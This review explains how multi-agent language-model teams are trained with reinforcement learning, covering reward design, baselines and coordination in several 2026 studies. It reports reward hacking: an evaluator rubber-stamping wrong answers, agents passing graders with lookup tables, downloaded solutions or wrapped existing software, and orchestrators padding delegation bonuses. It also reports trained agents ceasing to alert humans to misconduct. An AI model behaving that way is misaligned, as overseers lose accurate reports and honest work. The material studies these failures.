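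The team reward explains why the evaluators stopped looking for errors. In the earlier example of a writer and a checker, the checker is rewarded for catching an error only if the writer then fixes it. At 1.7B and step 260, the generator later solved 293 of the 808 problems where its first attempt was unfinished and wrong, but none of the 67 where it was finished and wrong. Sending back a finished wrong answer therefore brought no reward. In the untrained 4B team, retries turned 41 finished wrong answers into right ones, but 37 right first answers ended up wrong, so even an evaluator with some judgement barely raised the score.

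The generator learned to rely on the retries. At 1.7B parameters, the share of first attempts that hit the 5,120-token limit rose from 3% before training to 58% at the best checkpoint. The generator continued in its next turn, so the evaluator in effect let it write a longer answer. Of the attempts that finished, 89% were correct, compared with about 71% of the single agent's finished answers. Because a finished answer was now likely to be correct, an evaluator that checked only whether answers were finished was useful to the team.

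A fixed rule can do that job. Zeng and colleagues removed the evaluator and told the generator to continue whenever it hit the limit. Accuracy was 60.4% at 1.7B and 74.9% at 4B, about the same as with the trained evaluator, with half as many model calls. At 0.6B, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 34.3%, because the evaluator had been doing part of the generator's job. In 344 of the 408 problems that the 0.6B team solved after a wrong first attempt, the right answer appeared in the evaluator's output before the generator's.

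The evaluator approved 97 of 99 wrong answers, which amounts to approving without checking. As with ReMA's idle reasoner, the roles' incentives do not conflict. The team loses little as long as the generator cannot repair a finished mistake. The harm would come if someone outside the team took the evaluator's approval as independent evidence that an answer was right.

### Wrong answers that earn the reward

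Under a team reward, a voter can answer wrongly and still earn a reward of 1 because the other two are right. Zeng and colleagues call such outputs "rewarded but wrong". In mathematics, averaged over the sampled checkpoints, they made up 25% of the voters' rewarded outputs, 36% of the workers' and, by definition, none of the single agent's.

For a generator's first attempt, this may be fair, since an unfinished solution can be useful to the next attempt. It makes less sense for a voter. Suppose the team is right whenever at least two of the three voters are, and the other two are each right with probability p, independently. If the third voter is right, the team succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and if it is wrong, with probability p². The difference is

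1 − (1 − p)² − p² = 2p(1 − p)

which is the probability that the other two disagree. Being right raises the voter's expected reward by 0.5 when p is 0.5, and by only 0.18 when p is 0.9. A reward for the voter's own answer would always differ by 1. The team reward still points the right way, but the signal is weaker, and it fades as the voters improve.

A team reward can also leave workers' sloppiness unpunished. In one programming team at 0.6B, the workers stopped closing their code blocks, which made their own answers invalid to an automatic grader. The synthesizer closed the block in the final answer, so the omission did not affect the team's reward.

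Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of the reward in the 1.7B voting team with separate weights. They scored each voter on its own answer, kept scoring the aggregator on the final answer, and left everything else unchanged. The team's best accuracy rose from 50.9% to 56.0%. It also learned faster, reaching 48.9% at step 90, compared with 42.7% under the team reward. This fits the formula, in which the team reward gives a weaker signal. Scoring voters separately carries little risk of conflict with the team's goal here, because a voter that answers correctly can hardly hurt a majority vote.

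Even with the new reward, the voters did not outperform the single agent. They still fell behind it after the peak at step 190, though by less than under the team reward, so the team reward had widened this late gap but not created it. As a further control, Zeng and colleagues trained one agent without a team, on its own answers, but updated its weights as often as they had updated the voters'. Its accuracy peaked at 50.2% and then fell by 7.4 points, so the late decline must come from how training updates the weights.

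### Shared weights and short outputs

When roles share weights, the loss formula determines how much each role influences them. The formula first averages over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs, so an output of 200 tokens counts as much as one of 2,000, and each token in the shorter output counts ten times as much as a token in the longer one. ReMA's averaging over turns has a similar effect on long and short runs.

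In the 1.7B voting team on mathematics, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average, and each voter wrote 2,241. The aggregator writes one of the four outputs in a run, so an equal split would give it 25% of the gradient used to update the weights. Its measured share was 76% to 90% at 1.7B and 91% to 96% at 4B.

Equal weight per output alone does not explain a share above 25%. Another likely reason is that the pushes from different tokens partly cancel when averaged, and cancel more over a long output. If they pointed in random directions, the average would shrink with the square root of the output's length, giving the aggregator a share of about 68%. In the programming version of the same team, where the two roles write outputs of similar length, the aggregator's share was between 15% and 33%.

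Most of the updates to the shared weights thus came from the aggregator, which had the easiest job. By the last checkpoint, it chose the answer of a two-to-one majority in 235 of 263 cases, and its final answers were only 0.4 points more accurate than a plain count of the votes. The voters, which had to solve the problems, learned slowly.

To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each role's loss by its average output length, which shifts the gradient towards the voters. The shared-weights team then made 90% of its gain in 136 steps instead of 281, compared with 109 for the team with separate weights. The change also closed 56% of the early gap between its voters and those with separate weights. But after its peak, the reweighted team lost 14.5 points, and its voters' answers hit the length limit more than twice as often as before. The original weighting had slowed the voters'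 learning, which seems to have protected them from the decline.

### Separate weights and drift

Separate weights remove the competition between roles, but the 1.7B and 4B teams with voters or workers declined after their peak in mathematics. The 4B voting team fell from 68.1% to 54.9%. Zeng and colleagues trace this to the role with three copies. Their trainer processes outputs in batches of fixed size, so in each training step it updates the voters' adapter three times and the aggregator's once. In what they call drift, the voters' adapter kept moving in much the same direction for longer than random noise would explain, and the voters' predictions became increasingly uncertain.

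The remedy was to combine all the voters' outputs into one larger batch, so that their adapter also got one update per step. The table compares the 1.7B voting team's runs in mathematics, including steps after 300 for runs that went on longer.

| Run | Updates per step to the voters' weights | Best accuracy (step) | Change by last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward, separate weights | 3 | 50.9 (190) | −10.2 |
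| Voters scored on their own answers | 3 | 56.0 (190) | −8.3 |
| Team reward, one larger batch | 1 | 60.9 (470) | −2.0 |
| Team reward, shared weights | 4 | 48.6 (400) | −0.9 |
| Shared weights, loss reweighted by length | 4 | 49.2 (190) | −14.5 |
| Single agent | 1 | 53.9 (390) | −0.5 |

With the larger batch and an unchanged team reward, accuracy rose to 60.9%. This gain was bigger than the one from scoring voters on their own answers, but it took longer. At step 190, accuracy was only 51.1% with the larger batch, compared with 56.0% with the voters' own reward. Nobody has combined the two changes, so it is unclear whether the gains would add together.

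The results also don't yet show that the larger batch prevents drift. The original run peaked after 570 updates to the voters' adapter, and the new one ended after only 500. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe the decline as delayed. The single agent had received only 430 updates by its last checkpoint, so its advantage in stability may not last either.

In the teams with workers, the drift also shifted work from the workers to the synthesizer. In the 4B team with separate weights, the share of problems that at least one worker got right fell from 69% at step 120 to 47% at step 180. The team's accuracy fell only from 66% to 60%, which understated the workers' decline. In 16% of runs, up from 2.5%, the synthesizer gave the right answer although no worker had, presumably by finishing the workers' cut-off solutions or solving the problem again. By step 180, 42% of the workers' wrong outputs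 were earning the reward.

### A baseline for each agent

Another weakness in the training formula can stop a team from using one of its agents at all. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a team to answer questions with a search engine. A checking agent decides whether the team has enough evidence, then calls either a search agent or an answer agent. All three agents receive the same outcome reward, but the search agent takes part in only some runs.

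Standard GRPO gives all the agents the same baseline. Suppose the team attempts one question eight times and succeeds six times. It uses the search agent in four of the eight runs, and two of those four succeed. With the group's average reward of 0.75, the search agent gets an advantage of +0.58 in each successful run and −1.73 in each failed one. These add up to −2.3, so on balance training makes the search agent's outputs less likely.

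Dr. MAS leaves the reward alone and gives each agent k its own baseline:

Aₖ = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over that agent's own outputs. In the example, μₖ and σₖ are both 0.5, so successes get +1 and failures −1, and the pushes balance. The change also keeps the updates to a similar size across agents. Feng and colleagues show that, apart from a correction they find to be small, a common baseline multiplies the average squared size of an agent's update by

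(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

with μ and σ taken over the whole group. Here the factor is 1.67, and it grows without limit as an agent's average moves away from the group's. With an agent's own baseline, it is always 1.

The biggest effect was in a search team built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with separate weights. With a common baseline, the team learned never to call the search agent and averaged 28.0% across seven question sets. With separate baselines, it averaged 43.8%, slightly above the 42.1% of a single agent trained with GRPO. The two teams had the same reward and differed only in the baseline, although the failure to delegate looks like an organisational problem. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to sudden, very large updates.

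Feng and colleagues report average improvements of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search relative to the starting scores, or 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the average search gain came from the one team that had stopped searching. In the other three search settings, separate baselines added only 1 to 2.4 points.

A separate baseline for each agent corrects the scale of its updates but doesn't separate useful searches from useless ones within a successful run. Feng and colleagues leave that problem open. Zeng and colleagues used a separate baseline for each role in all 36 of their settings, so a shared baseline cannot explain why their evaluator approved finished work that was wrong or why their voters fell behind the single agent.

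## One outcome for an organisation of nine agents: Avalon-M1

ReMA's two agents and the three- to five-agent workflows of Zeng and colleagues followed a fixed plan, and most did no better than one well-trained agent. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at the company General Reasoning tried a plain team reward on a much larger system. Their model has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token, and runs as an organisation of up to nine agents that can work for hours and decide for themselves how to divide a task.

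A chief agent reads the task, writes a plan and hires up to eight specialists. It names each role, for example "Data Engineer", writes the job description, and can hire or fire at any time. The agents post to channels on a message board, send each other private messages, keep documents in an archive and can read the complete record of any teammate's work. They all share weights. Zarov and colleagues trained every agent, whereas the developers of Kimi K2.5 froze the workers and trained only the agent that directs them.

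Training began with fine-tuning the base model on 38,374 examples generated by another model, GLM-5.2. It continued with 200 steps of reinforcement learning in 147 environments. An environment is a family of tasks with its own scoring, such as rebuilding a software library in another language, writing research reports or betting on a sports season.

### The reward and its added terms

The reward for a run is everything the organisation earns before the run ends,

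R = Σₖ Σₜ rₖₜ

where rₖₜ is what agent k earns at token t. The advantage comes from comparing R across a group of 16 runs of the same task, as in GRPO, and it applies to every token that any of the agents wrote.

A team reward alone gives agents no reason to work in parallel, because one agent that reaches the same result more slowly earns the same reward. Zarov and colleagues therefore stop each run at a time limit, which they raised from two hours to just over five during training, and they favour tasks that can be scored at any point, for example by the share of tests passed so far. If one agent earns 10 points an hour, and two agents working together each lose a fifth of their time to coordination, then after five hours the single agent has 50 points and the pair has 80. On a task that one agent can finish well within the limit, the pair gains nothing by being faster. Between 35% and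 50% of runs in a typical training step reached the limit.

Several other terms modify this reward:

- a penalty of 0.1 per token on a turn with a malformed tool call, and 0.05 per token on a step whose tool call caused an error;
- a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows;
- masks that exclude some text from training, such as long repetitions and, in several environments where a run can lose points, whole runs that earned nothing.

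The hiring penalty matters most for interpreting the results. Each run has a budget b, the largest number of specialists the organisation may hire. In a fifth of the runs b is 0, so one agent works alone. In the rest, an organisation that hires h specialists has w × (b − h) subtracted from its reward, where the weight w depends on the environment. Within the budget, an extra hire therefore raises the reward unless it lowers the task score by w or more. Zarov and colleagues added the penalty to force the model to learn to work in organisations, so the size of its organisations is not evidence that larger ones did the task better.

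The penalty could also affect what the specialists do, though it doesn't dictate it. If a job splits naturally into four parts, a chief agent with eight places to fill has to invent four more roles, and reviewing is an obvious one. The software around the model also imposes a chief agent from the start and gives specialists a tool for reporting to it. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that this structure, the fine-tuning examples and the human writing in the base model's training data may all have shaped the roles that appeared.

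### Organisations against one agent

Reinforcement learning raised the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers single agents as well as organisations with budgets of two, four and eight, so the gain includes improvements in how each agent works on its own.

At the end of training, the organisation with a budget of eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. The table gives scores in per cent for six benchmarks. "Same tokens" is a single agent that may not submit an answer until it has written as many tokens as the eight-specialist organisation. In "Eight attempts", eight agents work without communicating, and the same model then picks one of their answers. The last row is the plain average over the 14 benchmarks with scores for all six set-ups.

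| Benchmark | Alone | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Same tokens | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
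| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Average of 14 | 52.2 | 56.7 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

Most of the organisation's gain over a lone agent comes from extra computation. On the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the lone agent and the token-matched test was run, a single agent given the same number of tokens as the organisation recovers about four fifths of the gain. This selection favours the organisation because it excludes the benchmarks where the organisation lost. Across all 14 benchmarks, the single agent recovers about nine tenths of the gain.

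The organisation's clearer advantage is speed. The token-matched agent took about three times as long on average. On olympiad problems, for example, it took 132 minutes per problem, compared with 48 for the organisation. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from logs at a fixed rate of 50 output tokens per second, to remove the effects of a busy server. Eight separate attempts took almost twice as long as the organisation, because the selector has to wait for the slowest attempt and then read all eight.

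Bigger organisations did not do better on average, and the budget of eight did worse than the budget of four on the olympiad proofs and both coding benchmarks. The coding losses are only a few tasks: two of 51 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the score fell from 27.5% to 23.5%, and six of 89 on Terminal-Bench. But an organisation with a budget of eight can hire only two specialists when that works better, and the hiring penalty trained it not to.

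Some of the benefit seems to come from training. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia trained from the same base model, lost 2.7 points on average when it ran as an eight-specialist organisation in the same software. Zarov and colleagues point out that this drop may be due to unfamiliarity with the software rather than worse coordination.

### Leads, reviewers and offers of help

In 15 environments where the organisation builds software, lead roles such as "Lead Engineer" made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 steps and 11% by the end. On EdgeBench, a held-out set of long research and engineering tasks, their share rose from about 2% to 8%. These leads became central to their teams. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another specialist's, and the chief agent read it 25 times as often.

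A lead of this kind is more a principal builder than a manager. It made twice as many calls to production tools as the other specialists and spent 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Zarov and colleagues compare the arrangement to the "surgical team" that Fred Brooks described in *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which one programmer writes the central work and the rest support it. Opening plans also shifted toward this arrangement. The share that split a program into components, one per agent, fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one builder supported by testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%.

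However, hierarchy can form without joint training. Zarov and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which a hundred agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, with only messaging tools, formed two tiers during a single task. In Avalon-M1, the evidence that training had an effect is the change between early and late checkpoints.

The share of runs with peer review, in which one agent assessed another's work and gave a verdict, also rose, from 40% to 67%. The average run grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours as the time limit rose, and a longer run has more opportunities to contain a review. But the tokens used to write and read reviews rose from 900 to 2,900 per hour of activity, so run length does not explain the whole increase. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%. There is no hourly figure for this, so it is harder to say how much of the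 rise reflects a change in behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues' evaluator learned to check only whether an answer was complete, because catching a mistake in a complete answer earned nothing. Some of the reviews in Avalon-M1 went much further. In a proof task, a critic gave a counterexample to a teammate's lemma, and the team submitted a different proof that earned full marks. In a betting task, an analyst found that a colleague's model lost money on data it had not seen, and the chief agent ordered trading to stop. One likely reason is that these teams had hours to act on a correction. The examples are a selection, though, and include a reviewer who wrongly "corrected" a teammate's chemistry. Zarov and colleagues did not measure how often reviews were right or how much they added to the score.

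The specialists do not seem to have gone idle as ReMA's reasoner did. According to curves fitted to long tasks, an organisation with eight specialists takes about 5.3 times as many turns as one with a single specialist, but writes only about 2.3 times as much code. The amount of code does not grow eightfold partly because both organisations' totals include the chief agent's own work, and partly because some tasks have a fixed specification that leaves little for additional agents to write.

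Coordination accounts for some of the remaining effort, taking 12% of working time with a budget of one specialist and 30% with eight. If every link between two agents takes up a fraction c of each agent's time, a team of n agents that all talk to each other spends a share c(n − 1) on coordination, which grows linearly with team size. In a reporting tree, the average share is 2c(n − 1)/n, which levels off at 2c. The tree formula fits the data well and the other formula fits badly. But this result depends on whether use of the archive counts as coordination, and specialists coordinated mostly with each other, not with the chief agent as they would in a tree. In teams with budgets of five to eight, specialists spent about 12% of their time on each other late in training and at most about 3% on the chief agent.

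Within a group of runs of the same task, larger teams scored best when they spent 15% to 20% of their time on coordination. The typical eight-specialist team spent more than that. This may mean that training with the team reward had not yet eliminated unnecessary messages, but harder problems may also require more coordination.

### Shortcuts in the software tasks

A team reward can reinforce shortcuts if the score it is based on is flawed. During training, Zarov and colleagues audited the runs and made 305 fixes in 114 environments. In 15 of them, the shortcut was what they call delegation, where the submitted program handed its job to existing software, not where one agent handed work to another. One organisation had to write a Redis database server from scratch in Rust, but submitted a Rust program that started a server written in Python. Another submitted a C compiler whose output called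 gcc, an existing C compiler.

When one way of cheating was blocked, agents often found another. In one set of coding tasks, the history contained the solutions. After a fix hid them, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the code or the correction from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. In the compiler environment, one agent ran gcc on the public test programs and stored the results in a lookup table. This scored 1,247 points, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

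Single agents also learn such shortcuts, so the team reward did not create them, but it does affect who has a reason to object. Every agent in the organisation gets the advantage from a successful shortcut, including a reviewer that approved it, and a reviewer that exposes it lowers its own reward along with everyone else's. More peer review therefore does not protect against shortcuts that raise the score, unless reviewers object for reasons that do not come from the reward.

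Adding up all agents' points can also count the same work more than once, because several agents can earn points for it if the grader scores every submission it receives. Zarov and colleagues adopted a fix for repeated grading in 48 environments.

### Refusing and reporting

Nothing in the reward concerned people outside the organisation. To see how this affected behaviour, Zarov and colleagues tested ten checkpoints, from step 50 to step 200, in three scenarios that called for refusing a harmful act and reporting it to humans.

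Refusal stayed near-universal. No agent took control from its human overseers or joined a cyberattack, and at every checkpoint at least 99% of agents refused to sign a falsified safety report. Reporting changed a great deal:

| Scenario | Step 50 | Later in training | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to take control: runs with a report | 100% | at most 7% from step 100 | at most 7% |
| Cyberattack: runs with a report | 77% | 20% at step 100, at most 3% from step 150 | 0% |
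| Falsified safety report: agents who report it | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190 | 53% |

The fall in reporting lasted in the first two scenarios. In the third, reporting recovered, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 is not statistically significant. Most agents noticed the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, agents considered alerting a human in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, although this fell to 70% at step 200.

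Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents became inward-looking because training never rewarded them for telling anybody outside the organisation. They add that their experiments do not isolate the cause, because they included neither a single agent trained on the same tasks nor an organisation trained with another reward. The decline could come from the team reward, the time limit or reinforcement learning on long tasks in general. The time limit may plausibly have contributed, since messaging an outsider takes time that could have been spent on the task. Zarov and colleagues also cite a study of single agents in which more complex tasks and additional alternatives to reporting reduced whistleblowing.

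The contrast with peer review fits their suggestion. Agents learned to tell teammates about errors more often, which can raise the common score. In two scenarios, they almost stopped telling humans about misconduct, an act that cannot raise the score.

Cooperation also became less reliable in games where each agent had its own payoff. In a public-goods game without punishment, agents gave 49% of their money to the common pool at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200, so contributions swung widely but ended close to where they were at step 50. With punishment available, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. In a stag hunt, where cooperation gives the highest payoff but only if enough others join, the share of agents who cooperated fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the agents more often mentioned the safety of a guaranteed payoff, but not self-interest.

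The team reward offers a partial explanation. In training, teammates always receive the same reward, so an agent never has to decide whether to trust the others with something of its own. It can learn to help under those conditions without learning to cooperate when helping leaves it worse off.

### Noise from eight colleagues

An agent that shares one advantage with eight others has to learn from a score that mostly reflects what they did. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, a 2026 paper on training large groups of agents, approximates the variance of one agent's update as

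σ²(own) + (N − 1) × σ²(others)

where N is the number of agents, the first term comes from the agent's own random choices, and σ²(others) is the noise that each colleague adds. If every agent contributes equally, an agent in a team of nine gets an update with nine times the variance it would have alone, and training needs nine times as many runs for the same precision.

The same thing happens within one agent's work. *Critical-State RL* (2026) analyses a run with K decisions that each add independently to the reward. Crediting every decision with the total reward leaves the average update unchanged, but the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to K. The effect is more severe in a simple cooperative game in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), where the probability that an update points in the right direction falls exponentially with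 the number of agents.

Zarov and colleagues dealt with the noise mainly by collecting very many runs. Each training step used 3,200 runs at first (200 groups of 16) and up to 14,400 later (900 groups). They also chose more often the environments where scores were changing and the tasks with large advantages, so that fewer runs were wasted. Even so, they estimate that they stayed below the critical batch size, beyond which more runs per step bring little further benefit. Episodes of up to millions of tokens and a batch spread over many environments add to the noise from having several agents. Zarov and colleagues do not know whether the approach would work for organisations of hundreds of agents.

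Zarov and colleagues' results show that a team reward can train an organisation of nine agents without any estimate of individual contributions. Such estimates might still help, but the team did no run with per-agent credit to test this. They also did no single-agent run with matched training compute, which they say they lacked the resources for. About 90% of the training tokens came from organisations, so the lone agent in their benchmark comparisons had relatively little practice working alone.

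### The missing comparisons in a smaller team

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, made both kinds of comparison with much smaller models. Their teams consist of four copies of one model, with no chief agent and no assigned roles. The agents work at the same time and can message each other whenever they choose. Every agent receives the team reward

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

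where S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise. Because the reward depends on the best result, not a sum over agents, a larger team earns more only if the additional agents help. There is no penalty for working alone.

In one task, each agent knows one number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the complete sorted list. Teams trained on the team reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams in which each agent was rewarded only for its own list. Agents rewarded individually increasingly waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many stopped sending altogether. Sending a number helps only teammates, so the individual reward gave agents no reason to do it.

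The baseline probably made withholding even more attractive. For individual rewards, Jha and colleagues compared each agent's reward with the average for all 32 agents that attempted the same problem, including its own teammates. If an agent's message helps three teammates succeed where they would have failed, that average rises by about 3/32 and the sender's advantage falls. A baseline is harmless only if it does not depend on the action being evaluated, and this one depended on the sender's message.

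In a second task, agents search a branching maze for an exit. Agents rewarded only for reaching the exit themselves did about as well as those with the team reward. Reports from teammates help each agent find the exit, so each agent benefits individually from sharing. But success fell by 19 percentage points when Jha and colleagues disabled messages and kept the team reward.

The paper also uses the maze to compare team training with single-agent training. The solo agents had the same number of attempts per update and the same token allowance per agent, and a group of them counted as successful if any one reached the exit. The team's lead was not significant with four agents after correction for multiple tests, but with six it was about seven points and significant. Both approached perfect success at larger sizes, so communication mainly reduced the number of agents needed. These results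 come from one training run per condition, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters.

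## Paying the manager for delegating: Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

Zarov and colleagues trained every agent in Avalon-M1 and needed thousands of runs per training step to average out the noise. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can also work as a team, called Agent Swarm, but reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator. The orchestrator divides the task, creates each worker by writing its system prompt, and gives it a subtask. Each worker sends back a single message when it is done, and the orchestrator combines the results. According to Kimi's launch post, Agent Swarm can use up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps.

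### Why Moonshot froze the workers

The model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives unclear credit and unstable training as reasons for freezing the workers. As with the writer and checker, a team reward would reinforce the workers' poor work in successful runs and penalise their good work in failed ones. The report says less about the instability, but one likely cause is that an orchestrator has trouble learning to manage workers whose abilities keep changing.

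Moonshot therefore runs the workers on fixed, earlier checkpoints of the model. The workers' messages are input to the orchestrator, like the text of a web page, and only the orchestrator's own tokens enter the update. This removes the misdirected updates to workers but leaves some noise, because a sensible assignment still gets a negative advantage if the worker fails to carry it out.

The workers stay frozen throughout the training that the report describes, though Moonshot began with small workers to save computation and later switched to larger ones. Zhang's survey lists Kimi K2.5 as also assigning credit to individual workers. This presumably refers to parts of the orchestrator's reward that depend on the workers, since the workers' weights do not change.

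Moonshot seems to have kept this design. Kimi's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the system to a football team in which only the coach is trained. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* describes the same three-part reward for the next version. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, the page for the K3 version, mentions the same training method, now with up to 300 workers.

### A bonus for starting workers and a bonus for finished subtasks

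The orchestrator's reward for a run is

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

where r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting workers, and r_finish rewards it for the share of subtasks that workers complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses.

The starting bonus is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator with no practice at delegating does it badly, so at first its runs go better when it works alone. Training on the outcome then makes it delegate less, and it never gets enough practice to delegate well. Avalon-M1's hiring penalty also discourages working alone.

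A bonus for starting workers can cause the opposite failure, in which the orchestrator starts many workers without meaningfully dividing the task. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism, and the finish bonus is meant to prevent it.

Moonshot has not published the weights or the exact formulas for the bonuses, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the orchestrator can start up to ten workers, r_parallel is the share of the ten it starts, and r_finish is the share of subtasks completed, or zero if there are no subtasks. The weights are λ₁ = 0.3 and λ₂ = 0.2. The orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time alone and 70% of the time with one worker checking its answer.

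| Orchestrator's behaviour | Outcome only | With starting bonus | With both bonuses | Both weights halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Beginner's attempt: four workers, two finish | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| One useful worker, which finishes | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Ten useless workers, two finish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Ten workers with trivial subtasks, all finish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

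With the starting bonus, an orchestrator that still delegates badly earns more than it would by working alone, so it keeps practising delegation. But ten useless workers earn it 0.80, more than the 0.73 for one useful worker. The finish bonus reverses that order if most of the useless workers fail to finish, as they might with vague or impossible subtasks. If the orchestrator instead gives them trivial subtasks, such as repeating a sentence, all ten finish and the reward rises to 1.00.

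How easy this loophole is to exploit depends on what counts as a finished subtask. Moonshot's report refers to successfully completed subtasks but does not explain how the trainer checks them. Zhang interprets the term as rewarding workers for reaching the end of their run, which would be easy to do. Zhang also describes r_parallel as a reward for real speedup, which useless workers would not earn, but Moonshot's formula labels it an "instantiation reward".

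Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero during training, so that the orchestrator ends up optimising only the outcome. In the example, one useful worker earns more than ten trivial ones once the weights fall below about 74% of their starting values. Below about 45%, the beginner's attempt earns less than working alone, so the original problem returns if the weights fall that far before the orchestrator has become better at delegating. If they are reduced too late, nearly every run may already use trivial workers, which leaves training few better runs to reinforce.

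Zhang points out that Moonshot has not disclosed its schedule for reducing the delegation reward, and that the surveyed work offers no theory for choosing one. All the mixed rewards in the survey have weights set by hand. Zhang suggests tying the reduction to a measured sign that the orchestrator has learned to delegate, rather than to a fixed number of training steps.

### Counting steps on the longest path

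When the bonuses are gone, the orchestrator needs another reason to run workers in parallel. Moonshot supplies one by limiting the number of steps on the longest path through a run, where a step is roughly one tool call or other action. It divides the run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either acts itself or starts a group of workers, and the stage lasts as long as its slowest worker:

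critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest worker in stage t)

Suppose the task is to read 40 documents, at one step each.

- An orchestrator that reads them all itself uses 40 critical steps.
- If it spends one step assigning ten documents to each of four workers, the total is 1 + 10 = 11.
- If one of the four gets 37 documents and the others get one each, the total is 1 + 37 = 38.
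- If it starts ten workers that do nothing useful for one step and then reads everything itself, the total is 1 + 1 + 40 = 42.

Starting workers thus saves critical steps only if they take over a substantial part of the work and share it fairly evenly. Only the even split here would fit within a limit of 20 critical steps. Moonshot also built training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as broad searches, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads, but the prompts do not tell the orchestrator to use workers.

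Such a limit changes the first column of the earlier table. Suppose it cuts the success rate of an orchestrator working alone from 0.50 to 0.20 but leaves the rate at 0.40 when a beginner delegates to four workers. Even a beginner then gets more reward by delegating than by working alone, without any bonus. An orchestrator that creates ten trivial workers still does all the work itself, so its success rate is only 0.20.

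The limit does not penalise every useless worker. If the orchestrator starts six idle workers alongside the four readers, the longest path is still 11 steps. Once the bonus is gone, the idle workers no longer raise the orchestrator's score, but they still use computation.

During training, accuracy and the average number of workers running in parallel both rose gradually. If the bonuses had been the only reason to delegate, parallel work should have declined as their weights fell. The curves are consistent with the outcome reward having become the incentive to delegate, but Moonshot does not show when the weights reached zero. It also reports no training run without the starting bonus or without the finish bonus, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

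### Higher scores and shorter runs

The report compares the swarm with Kimi K2.5 working as a single agent, on two public search benchmarks and one that Moonshot built. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts) | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

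A single agent can get most of the BrowseComp gain by discarding its history each time its context fills up. It then scores 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. As Moonshot points out, a team has a similar advantage because each worker reads its own material and passes on only its result. Moonshot also reports that the swarm needs far fewer critical steps than this single agent. The large gain on the in-house benchmark is less surprising, since Moonshot designed the benchmark's tasks to reward parallel work.

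The speed gains are larger. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. Its advantage grew with the target score: as the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 units to more than 7, and the swarm's from about 0.6 to 1.6. Kimi's launch post describes the same 3-to-4.5-fold gain as a reduction in critical steps, which makes runs up to 4.5 times faster in wall-clock time. It also reports that total running time fell by 80% in internal tests.

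These comparisons do not hold total computation constant. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each worker up to 100. The comparisons are also between a team and a single agent, not between a trained orchestrator and an untrained one, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from the reward.

### DeepSeek's bonus for collaboration

DeepSeek used a related reward for the team mode of its September 2026 model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a lead agent that creates teammates, who all edit the same copy of the code and can message each other. Unlike Kimi's workers, these teammates persist, so the lead can wake an idle one with a new message. The lead reviews and tests the combined changes before giving the final answer.

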